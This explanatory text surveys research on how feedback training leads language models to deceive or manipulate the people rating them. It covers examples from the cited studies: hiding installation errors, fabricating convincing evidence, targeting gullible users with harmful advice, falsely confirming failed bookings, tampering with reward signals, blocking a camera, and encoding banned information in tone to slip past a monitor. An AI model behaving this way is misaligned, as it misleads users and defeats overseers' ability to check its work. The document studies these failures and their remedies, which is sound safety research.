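Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The policy can use full information about what happens, while the rater sees only part of it and judges based on that part and a belief about the rest. Ordinary RLHF treats the judgment as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore produces the policy with the highest value as estimated by the rater, which may not be the policy with the highest true value.

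The researchers define two ways in which these can differ. The *overestimation error* of a policy is the average amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, counting cases where it doesn't as zero. The *underestimation error* is the average shortfall, counted in the same way. Compared with a truly best policy, a policy shows

- *deceptive inflation* if its overestimation error is larger and it looks better to the rater;
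- *overjustification* if its underestimation error is smaller but its true value is lower.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and a rater reads only the log. The assistant first installs a driver, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. It gains 10 points if it succeeds, loses 5 if it fails openly and loses 6 if it hides the failure. It can hide any error message with a simple addition to the command. If CUDA does not appear in the log, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

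Suppose the installation works half the time and the rater considers both explanations of a silent log equally likely. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5 and stopping after the driver is worth 1, so the rater values a silent log at their average, −2. An open failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore makes a failure look 2 points better to the rater, although it makes the outcome 1 point worse.

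| What the assistant does after installing the driver | Value as the rater sees it | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3 |
| Stops | −2 | 1 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, an example of deceptive inflation. This requires no intention to deceive, as with the robot that only seemed to grasp an object. RLHF would stop selecting this policy if the rater were suspicious enough to think a silent log was more than five-sixths likely to conceal a failure.

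But a suspicious rater can cause the opposite fault. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should now stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater would value the resulting silent log at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects a policy that attempts the installation, because stopping would look like hiding a failure. This is overjustification, and it scores 3.5 points less on average than stopping. In another of the paper's examples, the assistant proves that it did the work by producing long logs that the rater doesn't want.

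Lang and colleagues prove that, in their model, if what happened fully determines what the rater sees and RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same holds for DPO. The proof assumes that raters estimate value consistently from their beliefs, but the researchers expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

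One possible remedy is to give the training algorithm information about what the rater could not see. In small simulations, an algorithm given the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF did not, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck. Different reward functions can also lead the rater to make the same choices, and then no algorithm can determine which function is correct. A simpler option for the retailer would be to show annotators the chatbot's searches and have them check a sample in full. This costs more per comparison and helps only as far as the annotators understand what they see.

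### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Even a rater who can see everything may not have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge difficult answers under time limits. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program for a difficult problem. Ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

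The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter models with PPO and compared evaluations of 250 questions per task before and after training. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because the students also tended to write a few simple tests.

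| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, the models became better at winning approval, but their true accuracy barely changed. In one case, the evaluators did worse than chance. The evaluators made at least as much effort as before. The readers used all three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

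The researchers examined how the wrong answers had become more convincing. Before training, a model might defend one answer and end up arguing for the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more believable. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes students usually looked for. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training.

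The study used small models that are now old, and the design of its programming experiment partly guaranteed the result, since rewarding a model for passing two easy tests should produce programs that pass easy tests. But that reward correlated with the students' judgments (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' judgments correlated with each other (0.63). This objection applies less to the reading experiment, because both of its reward models came from human feedback.

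Giving raters more time may not be enough. One of the reading models was trained on feedback from people who judged arguments with no time limit, and the training still raised approval of wrong answers by 24 points. Errors in the reward model, rather than in the people's judgments, could have caused part of that rise.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model in their own study. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

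### Rewards that a program can check

The most direct remedy is to replace human raters with a program wherever a program can check the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead of for human approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

However, the check has to cover what matters. A program could also check whether code passed two easy tests, but rewarding that produced programs that misled the students. The full benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people with no time limit. Such a reward still depends on human judgment, but people exercise it when writing the tests, where they can take more care than a rater with ten minutes.

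Training on checkable tasks does not necessarily make a model more candid elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions rose most during its last stage of training, which used checkable rewards, from 81.8% to 93.5%. Tülu 3's rose by only 1.5 points at the same stage, so the effect is not consistent, and its cause is unclear. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model rewarded for correct mathematics will contradict users on other subjects.

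### Critics and debates

When no program can check an answer, another AI may be able to help the rater. A critic model reads the reply and points out possible errors. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and the rater decides which model is right. Both methods rely on the idea that errors are easier to confirm than to find. A reader with three minutes can check one sentence that a critic points to, even though she doesn't have time to check a long passage against an argument.

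Evaluators approved 47.9% of wrong programs after training. If a critic pointed out half of the errors they missed, and they believed it every time, that rate would fall to about 24%. But the critic would also have to be accurate, because if it raised convincing objections to one correct program in five, evaluators would wrongly reject those programs.

There is little evidence on this point. Wen and colleagues note that most research on critiques, debate and similar methods has not tested the errors that matter here, which are subtle ones that mislead people. These methods should work best when a rater can check an objection independently, for example by running a test that makes the program fail. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, crowd workers could not look anything up, so for the hardest misconceptions a critique might only have given them a second persuasive argument.

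If developers train the critic by having people reward critiques that seem helpful, it can learn to raise objections that sound good, just as the policy learned to give answers that sound good. Developers could avoid this by rewarding only objections that a test confirms, but that would limit the critic to problems that have a test.

### Written principles and rubrics

Rubrics reduce reliance on a rater's overall impression. For the washing-machine chat, the AI judge's criteria might include correcting the customer's mistake about spin speed and mentioning repair records. The judge then applies the same criteria to every reply, and a pleasant tone earns no credit unless it is on the list. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* presents its results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on oversight by models, because the bias it describes comes from human preferences.

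An experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives an early indication of how much a written instruction can do. They put a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to it, in front of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The reward model then chose truthful answers somewhat more often, but it still did much worse than an ideal scorer that always favoured the truth. In a test on the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the instruction chose among 4,096 answers from a deliberately sycophantic model. It picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal scorer, because it often did not give the highest score to the truthful answers available.

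An instruction to be truthful helps only if the judge can recognise the truth. AI judges may also have learned from human preferences, so they can bring back the bias that the rubric was meant to remove. People still choose and weight the criteria. A policy can learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its purpose, for instance by mentioning repair records without using them.

Rubrics therefore work best where an expert can say in advance what a good reply must contain. The retailer's engineer can write down once that spin speed doesn't clean clothes, and the judge can apply this to thousands of conversations. If the engineer shares a customer's mistake about something else, the rubric will reward the chatbot for repeating it.

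## When the AI learns to influence the person who rates it

An annotator's preference for agreement or tendency to miss bugs exists before they read the reply, but a conversation can also change the person who rates it. Suppose the retailer's chatbot opens by telling a customer that most washing machines in her price range are badly made. When it then recommends an ordinary one, she is relieved and gives five stars. Without that opening, she would have given the same recommendation four, so the extra star comes entirely from her lowered expectations.

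### Two paths to a good rating

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such cases with *causal influence diagrams*. These are drawings in which a square stands for a decision by the AI, a diamond for its reward and a circle for anything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. In the washing-machine chat, two paths lead from the chatbot's decision to its reward:

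- reply → quality of the advice → rating
- reply → the customer's expectations → rating

The retailer wants the chatbot to earn its stars along the upper path. Everitt and colleagues call influencing something an *instrumental goal* if the AI can do it and doing it raises the reward. Only things on a path from a decision to the reward can qualify, which includes the customer's expectations but not the weather. Without such a path, the AI has no incentive to influence something, but a path shows only that the incentive may exist, since some customers might rate the advice the same whatever they had expected.

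The chatbot needs no plan to use the lower path, just as the robot needed none to seem to grasp an object. Suppose one opening in fifty happens to be gloomy, chats that begin that way earn 4.6 stars, and the rest earn 4.2. If the reward is the number of stars and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy opens gloomily 53% of the time. Everitt and colleagues describe this with a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, "competence often precedes comprehension". They also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to collect more likes, but do not claim that it has been proved.

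### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on simulated users to see what it would learn if it could influence them. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. Another AI wrote about 130,000 opening situations. In three of the four settings, a copy of Llama played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In the fourth, which was about risky acts, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because Llama was not realistic enough.

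After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the chatbot with KTO, which learns from ratings of single replies, then collected new conversations from the updated version.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user feels tempted by gambling, drugs, theft or the like | Support for giving in | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
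| Booking: the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on risky acts: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Having taken the risk, which the simulation made a good experience | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
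| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in most of these conversations, though it gave some bad advice on risky acts and tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy chat, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering stealing medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan as clever, described the theft as a temporary loan and advised her how to avoid notice. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

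Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming". They reserve the older term "feedback tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to the person, such as changes in her values.

### Singling out the few

Most people who tell a therapist about a drug problem would not reward encouragement to relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were *gameable*, meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval, and the rest rated sensibly. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, and gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

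Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 5 points and lowers anyone else's by 5, and 2% of users are gameable. If the chatbot encouraged everyone, its average rating would fall by 4.8 points. If it encouraged only users with a gullible profile, it would gain 5 points in those chats and lose nothing in the others. The chatbot therefore earns the highest reward only if it tells the two groups apart.

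The chatbot can also learn to target users by a cue unrelated to any weakness. In one follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in showing that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the gullible profiles. The researchers suspect that describing a user as gullible had made the chatbot more careful. Removing the profiles did not solve the problem, because the chatbot could still use what users wrote to decide whom to target. When gameable and other users opened with identical messages, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of chats with gameable users and 20% of chats with the others.

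A developer could easily overlook such a policy. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations resembled these therapy chats and 2% of the users in them were gameable, about one conversation in 5,000 would go wrong. Someone who read 1,000 conversations at random would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one of these.

### Two remedies and three tests

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of preferred and rejected replies. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data.

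GPT-4o-mini was also used to filter out harmful conversations before training. One version of the filter used a plain instruction, another a written set of principles, and a third a five-point scale of harm. A fourth used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

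In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. It learned this even though the judge could see the tool's error message, and the researchers had told the judge that users could not see it and that hiding an error counted as deception. Users would probably have discovered a false confirmation when they tried to travel, but users who decided to stay at home may never learn that the tool failed.

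Standard tests mostly missed the change. The researchers ran two sycophancy tests devised by Sharma and colleagues and one test of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. This result is expected if the chatbots behave badly only in response to certain cues, because the test questions don't contain those cues.

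Safety training even improved the test scores of chatbots that kept encouraging harmful behaviour in therapy chats, so a developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the training had worked. An AI judge could recognise the openly harmful replies in the therapy and political settings, but only when it read conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually cannot get.

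### What the chatbot wrote before it answered

The researchers also asked one of the therapy chatbots to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. The user in this test had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid that exhaustion would cost him his job. When his profile showed dependence on the chatbot, it concluded that he needed the drug to keep his job and that it should validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. It then told him to take a small dose. When his profile showed openness to other ways of coping, the chatbot listed the dangers of a relapse in its reasoning and offered him alternatives.

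In its reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what he had written. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". Yet when they asked the same chatbot whether recommending drug use could ever be excusable, it said no.

These texts are weak evidence of what went on inside the model, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer. The researchers also had to draw out detail with an instruction that repeatedly demanded the motive behind each motive. They don't claim to have shown an intention to manipulate. The narrower lesson for developers is that a kind-sounding rationale is no evidence that the advice is sound.

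### How much simulated users can show

A reader could object that the researchers built the result into the experiment. They told some simulated users to reward bad advice, and the chatbot learned to give it. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took up a harmful habit reliably enjoyed it. An AI also made most of the judgments about which replies were harmful.

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Their case depends heavily on the result for 2% of users, because that result requires only that a few real people sometimes reward advice that harms them. They also argue that running the experiment on real users would be costly and, in settings like therapy, ethically doubtful.

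This answers the objection to the therapy experiment fairly well, and the booking experiment needs even less defence, since no customer can see a hidden error. But it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a real product. Simulated users rated every reply, whereas Han and colleagues found hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. If gameable users left 2% of those hearts, a service with 100 million messages a day would collect 2,000 from them daily, mixed with 98,000 from other users and with whatever other rewards the company used. Longer conversations might give the AI more room to influence users, but when the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had with one or two.

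For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing to readers and programmers. They consider paid evaluators harder to game than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator and can learn only tricks that work on people in general. The Wen study supports the general idea that a model can learn to influence its raters, but it did not test whether a model singles out susceptible people.

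A later case, OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025, did involve thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. It is evidence that a model trained partly on such feedback can flatter people at scale. But it was a product release, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. General flattery is also a much cruder fault than targeting 2% of users.

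Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. This pattern fits their results, but such apps may attract more vulnerable people, and we can't tell from a handful of cases which part of a product was responsible.

### Removing the path

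Filters and safety data penalise some ways of influencing the rater, but they don't remove the incentive to do so. Another approach is to redesign the training so that influencing the rater doesn't increase the AI's reward.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to show how an agent can tamper with its own reward. The agent pushes objects into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. The user will correct the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the program's settings by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds and collects both.

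One solution is for the agent to evaluate its future with its current reward program, so that changing the program later gains it nothing. However, this can give the agent an incentive to prevent people from correcting it. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to avoid the user, and it goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its later behaviour would stay the same, it neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

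Another solution is to reward the agent according to the feedback a person would have given if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The retailer could try to predict how the customer would rate the recommendation if a neutral salesperson had talked to her beforehand. The agent would then gain nothing from the gloomy opening. But this prediction requires a good model of how conversations change people's ratings, which the retailer does not have.

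### Approval of actions

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, proposed a simpler design called the *approval-directed agent*. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay on a website of explanatory articles, begins from the worry that capable machines pursuing goals of their own could shape the future as much as people do. An approval-directed agent has no outcome to pursue. According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

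V(a) = the extent to which its human operator would consider *a* a good action, upon reflection.

The operator can approve an action because of its likely consequences, so the agent can still do useful long-term work. The foresight comes from the operator's judgment instead of from a search for whatever leads to a high score. An operator who knew why the chatbot was disparaging every machine in the customer's price range would not approve, even if doing so earned many stars later. This argument depends on approval "upon reflection", though, and a developer can collect only the approval that people actually give, which an action may also influence.

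### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses actions that distort the ratings they receive. Its example is a personal assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied and gradually makes her easier to satisfy. In the paper's method, the policy picks two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, the person rates the other, and training uses only the rating.

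Suppose honest advice deserves 6 points out of 10 and flattery deserves 5, but flattery puts the customer in a good mood that adds 3 points to her next rating. In ordinary training, flattery scores 8 and honest advice scores 6. If the chatbot instead chooses each half the time and she rates a separately chosen reply, she is in a good mood for half of her ratings, whichever kind of reply she is rating. Both kinds therefore gain 1.5 points on average, so honest advice scores 7.5 and flattery 6.5, which preserves the true difference of one point.

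The general proof follows the same line. If *k* is the action in question and *c* is the distortion caused by the action taken, the rating is

rating = true approval of *k* + c.

Because the policy chose the two actions independently, *c* is unrelated to *k*. It adds the same amount, on average, to the rating of every possible *k*, so it has no effect on the average update.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can raise its score by moving them. This table compares the results of two approval methods from the same family of algorithms with those of three other agents.

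| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Immediate approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with the switch to immediate approval. Agents trained on immediate approval did not seek out the blocks, but they moved them when they came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it.

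The detector failed in much the same way as the AI judges in the booking experiment. It caught all tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The experiment used an ideal approver, a program that had learned the task from the true reward and could answer about 100 million queries. The proof also assumes that the distortion affects all ratings equally. Flattery that lifts the customer's mood roughly fits this assumption, but flattery that convinces her that good advisers pay compliments violates it, because it raises her rating of flattery in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and say that their assumption is too strong for many real situations.

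Chatbots add a difficulty that the apple world lacks, because a person has to read a reply to rate it, whereas she can rate a proposal to move a block without anyone moving it. If the reply's wording misleads or charms her, it has already affected her judgment by the time she gives a score. Decoupling would still protect the retailer from replies that affect the customer's *later* ratings.

### Approval without later rewards

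Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply these ideas to language models that act over several steps. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to

reward now + all later rewards,

whereas MONA uses

reward now + an overseer's approval now.

With MONA, the overseer scores each step by how useful it is likely to be later, and no later reward counts towards that score. In ordinary training, the gloomy opening gets credit for the extra star at the end of the chat. With MONA, it gets only the score the overseer gave it at the time, and the overseer has no reason to prefer it to an honest opening. The overseer does not have to recognise the trick, as long as the trick does not look like an improvement.

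In each of three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same step-by-step scores, so that only the treatment of later rewards differed.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program that had to pass them. An AI judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better.

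In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while a positive cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone instead. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with more doubt, then decided accordingly. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information. The penalty had little to do with the ordinary model's use of tone. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and *rewarded* mentions of nationality, the model still conveyed it only through tone, probably because it already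 tended not to mention nationality.

The last experiment used a grid world in which a camera ended the game once it saw a box fall into a hole. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second box. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to look somewhat further ahead to do the task well, but within a range of lookahead distances they still did it without blocking the camera.

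### What the overseer must not see, and what it costs

These results depend on where the approval comes from. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers had a separate, fixed model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The summaries again began to convey nationality through their tone, because the score depended on how the other model reacted. Approval has to reflect whether a step seems sensible in advance. If it depends on what happened next, it again rewards the AI for influencing that outcome, which MONA was supposed to prevent.

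Even an expert forecast can cause problems. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who takes approval scores from a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and drive up the score without explaining why.

MONA's drawback is that the model cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer scoring each move in advance would probably have given it a low score. Discouraging such moves would only hurt a Go program, because the rules define winning exactly. In the programming experiment, the measured reward lost by using MONA was worthless anyway. The retailer's choice depends on whether it has more to fear from missing an unusually good sales conversation or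 from learning an unusually manipulative one. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that systems at the time probably did not need MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

MONA also doesn't guarantee good behaviour over several steps. It removes one incentive for multi-step tricks, but a model could have learned them elsewhere in its training.

### Influence within a single reply

A MONA model still has an incentive to influence the approval of its *current* step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot prevent sycophancy. If the customer approves of a flattering reply as soon as she reads it, the model is rewarded for flattery in that same step. In the programming experiment, the model could also have cheated in one step by writing a program that looked up the expected answers to its own tests.

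MONA would leave much of the problem unaddressed in the four settings that Williams and colleagues studied. It could help most with the advice on risky acts, where a reply led the user to do something that raised her later ratings. The therapy and political conversations consisted of a single reply, so there was no later reward to remove. A false booking confirmation also earned its good rating immediately.

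A long reply can contain several steps, criticizing the alternatives in the first paragraph and recommending a machine in the last. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. The overseer also needs to be someone other than the customer, with more time and more of the facts. In the booking experiment, such an overseer would see the error message and reject a claim that the booking had succeeded. But the AI judges in that experiment also saw the error message, and they let through many replies that talked users out of their trips.

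## Satisfaction now and outcomes later

The customer rates the chat three minutes after it ends, but the washing machine the chatbot recommended doesn't arrive until the following week. Even an overseer who knows everything the chatbot knew has to judge the recommendation before anyone can tell how it turned out. Another approach is to collect the rating later, or to simulate what happens later and collect the rating after the simulation.

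### The rating as a forecast

The customer's rating at the end of the chat is partly a forecast, and the chatbot can influence it.

Suppose the machine has to fit a 60-centimetre gap. One that fits is worth 1 point to her, and one that doesn't costs her 1 point. If she thinks after the chat that it will fit with probability b, she values the purchase at

b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1.

Before the chat she had no idea whether the machine would fit, so b was 0.5 and the value was 0. The chatbot assures her that it will, which raises b to 0.95 and the value to 0.9. If the machine is really 65 centimetres wide, the purchase is worth −1.

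In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call her estimate the *foresight value* and argue that training on it rewards a chatbot for creating unrealistic optimism. Unlike the gloomy opening, this tactic raises her expectations, and it works because she gives the rating before she is disappointed. The problem also differs from the hidden error messages that Lang and colleagues analysed, because a rater who reads the whole chat and sees everything the chatbot did still can't know how things will turn out.

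### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues built three simulated advice services: an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course platform. Each covers ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In every conversation the customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The chatbot sees all the listed information, but the customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest. She has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and in some versions she also wants the lowest price.

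Because the researchers know both the requirement and the table, they can calculate how well she did. Her *true utility* is

- 0 if she buys nothing;
- −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet the requirement;
- the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid, if she buys something suitable.

If two washing machines fit the gap, at $600 and $800, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.75.

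A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. It consulted the chatbots of two competing shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop whose service it preferred. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons per setting to train smaller Llama models, some with PPO and some with DPO.

When customers gave feedback at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In the shop setting, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with PPO reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71. Utility is negative only when a customer buys something unsuitable, so at least 71% of these customers must have done so. DPO lowered utility less, to −0.51, with a rating of 0.95. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern.

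In one conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Two of the three televisions could. The third was the cheapest at $953, but the table didn't specify whether it could play them. The chatbot told the customer that all three could and that the third was the cheapest, and the customer bought it.

### Rating after the outcome

The remedy that Liang and colleagues propose is *hindsight feedback*, which a rater gives after learning what followed from the advice. Waiting for real consequences would take too long, and it would be hard to justify letting people buy the wrong things in order to train a chatbot. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), therefore simulates the consequences:

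1. A real or simulated customer talks to the chatbot.
2. She decides what to buy, if anything.
3. Another model, the simulator, predicts how the purchase turns out, for instance whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. She judges the conversation in the light of this outcome.
5. PPO or DPO trains the chatbot on her feedback in the usual way.

Only the information behind the feedback changes, so a developer can keep the rest of its training process. In the shop, the seven-billion-parameter model now reached an average utility of 0.18 with either algorithm, which is much better than −0.71 but only a little better than the 0 that customers would get by buying nothing.

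The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 participants recruited online. Both chatbots used an eight-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Each participant got one shopping scenario and a requirement, and half were assigned to each chatbot. They asked about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

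| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The gap of 0.05 between the first ratings could easily be due to chance. A retailer that compared the two chatbots by their star ratings at the end of the chat would conclude that it hardly mattered which one it used. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher first ratings tended to have done better, but the researchers found no significant relationship between first rating and utility for the other chatbot.

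Training on shopping tasks alone also affected how the models performed on other tasks. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content, the original model scored 57% on question answering. Training on immediate feedback lowered this to 50%, while hindsight training left it almost unchanged at 58%. Sycophancy on another benchmark changed in the same directions, but only slightly.

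Llama-3.1-70B gave all the training feedback, and the participants only tested the finished chatbots. When the researchers checked this stand-in for people, it chose the same shop as the majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. But a stand-in that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts. The shopping was also artificial. It took about five minutes, the researchers supplied the requirement, and the outcome was a single indisputable fact, whereas a real washing machine can fit the gap and still disappoint its owner.

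### When the simulator is wrong

Nobody can accurately simulate the next ten years of a customer's life, but Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still remove the incentive to mislead, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told her. They replace the foresight value with a *hindsight value*, which depends on the simulator's model of the world and not on what the customer believes after the chat. The developer has to keep that model independent of her beliefs, for example by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Otherwise, a claim in the conversation that the machine is very quiet might lead the simulator to predict quiet nights.

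The 60-centimetre gap shows how this works. Let h be the probability that the chatbot's words lead her to buy, and q the simulator's estimate of the probability that the machine fits. Buying nothing is worth 0, so if she rates only the outcome, the average reward is

h × (2q − 1).

The chatbot can change h but not q. If q is below one half, every extra sale lowers the reward, so the chatbot loses reward by giving a false assurance. Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of fitting and the simulator estimates 30%. Despite this large error, the chatbot still gets the most reward by discouraging the purchase, because the simulator only has to be right about which choice is better.

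Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by using the chatbot's own seven-billion-parameter model to predict outcomes. It was less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter simulator, but utility after PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

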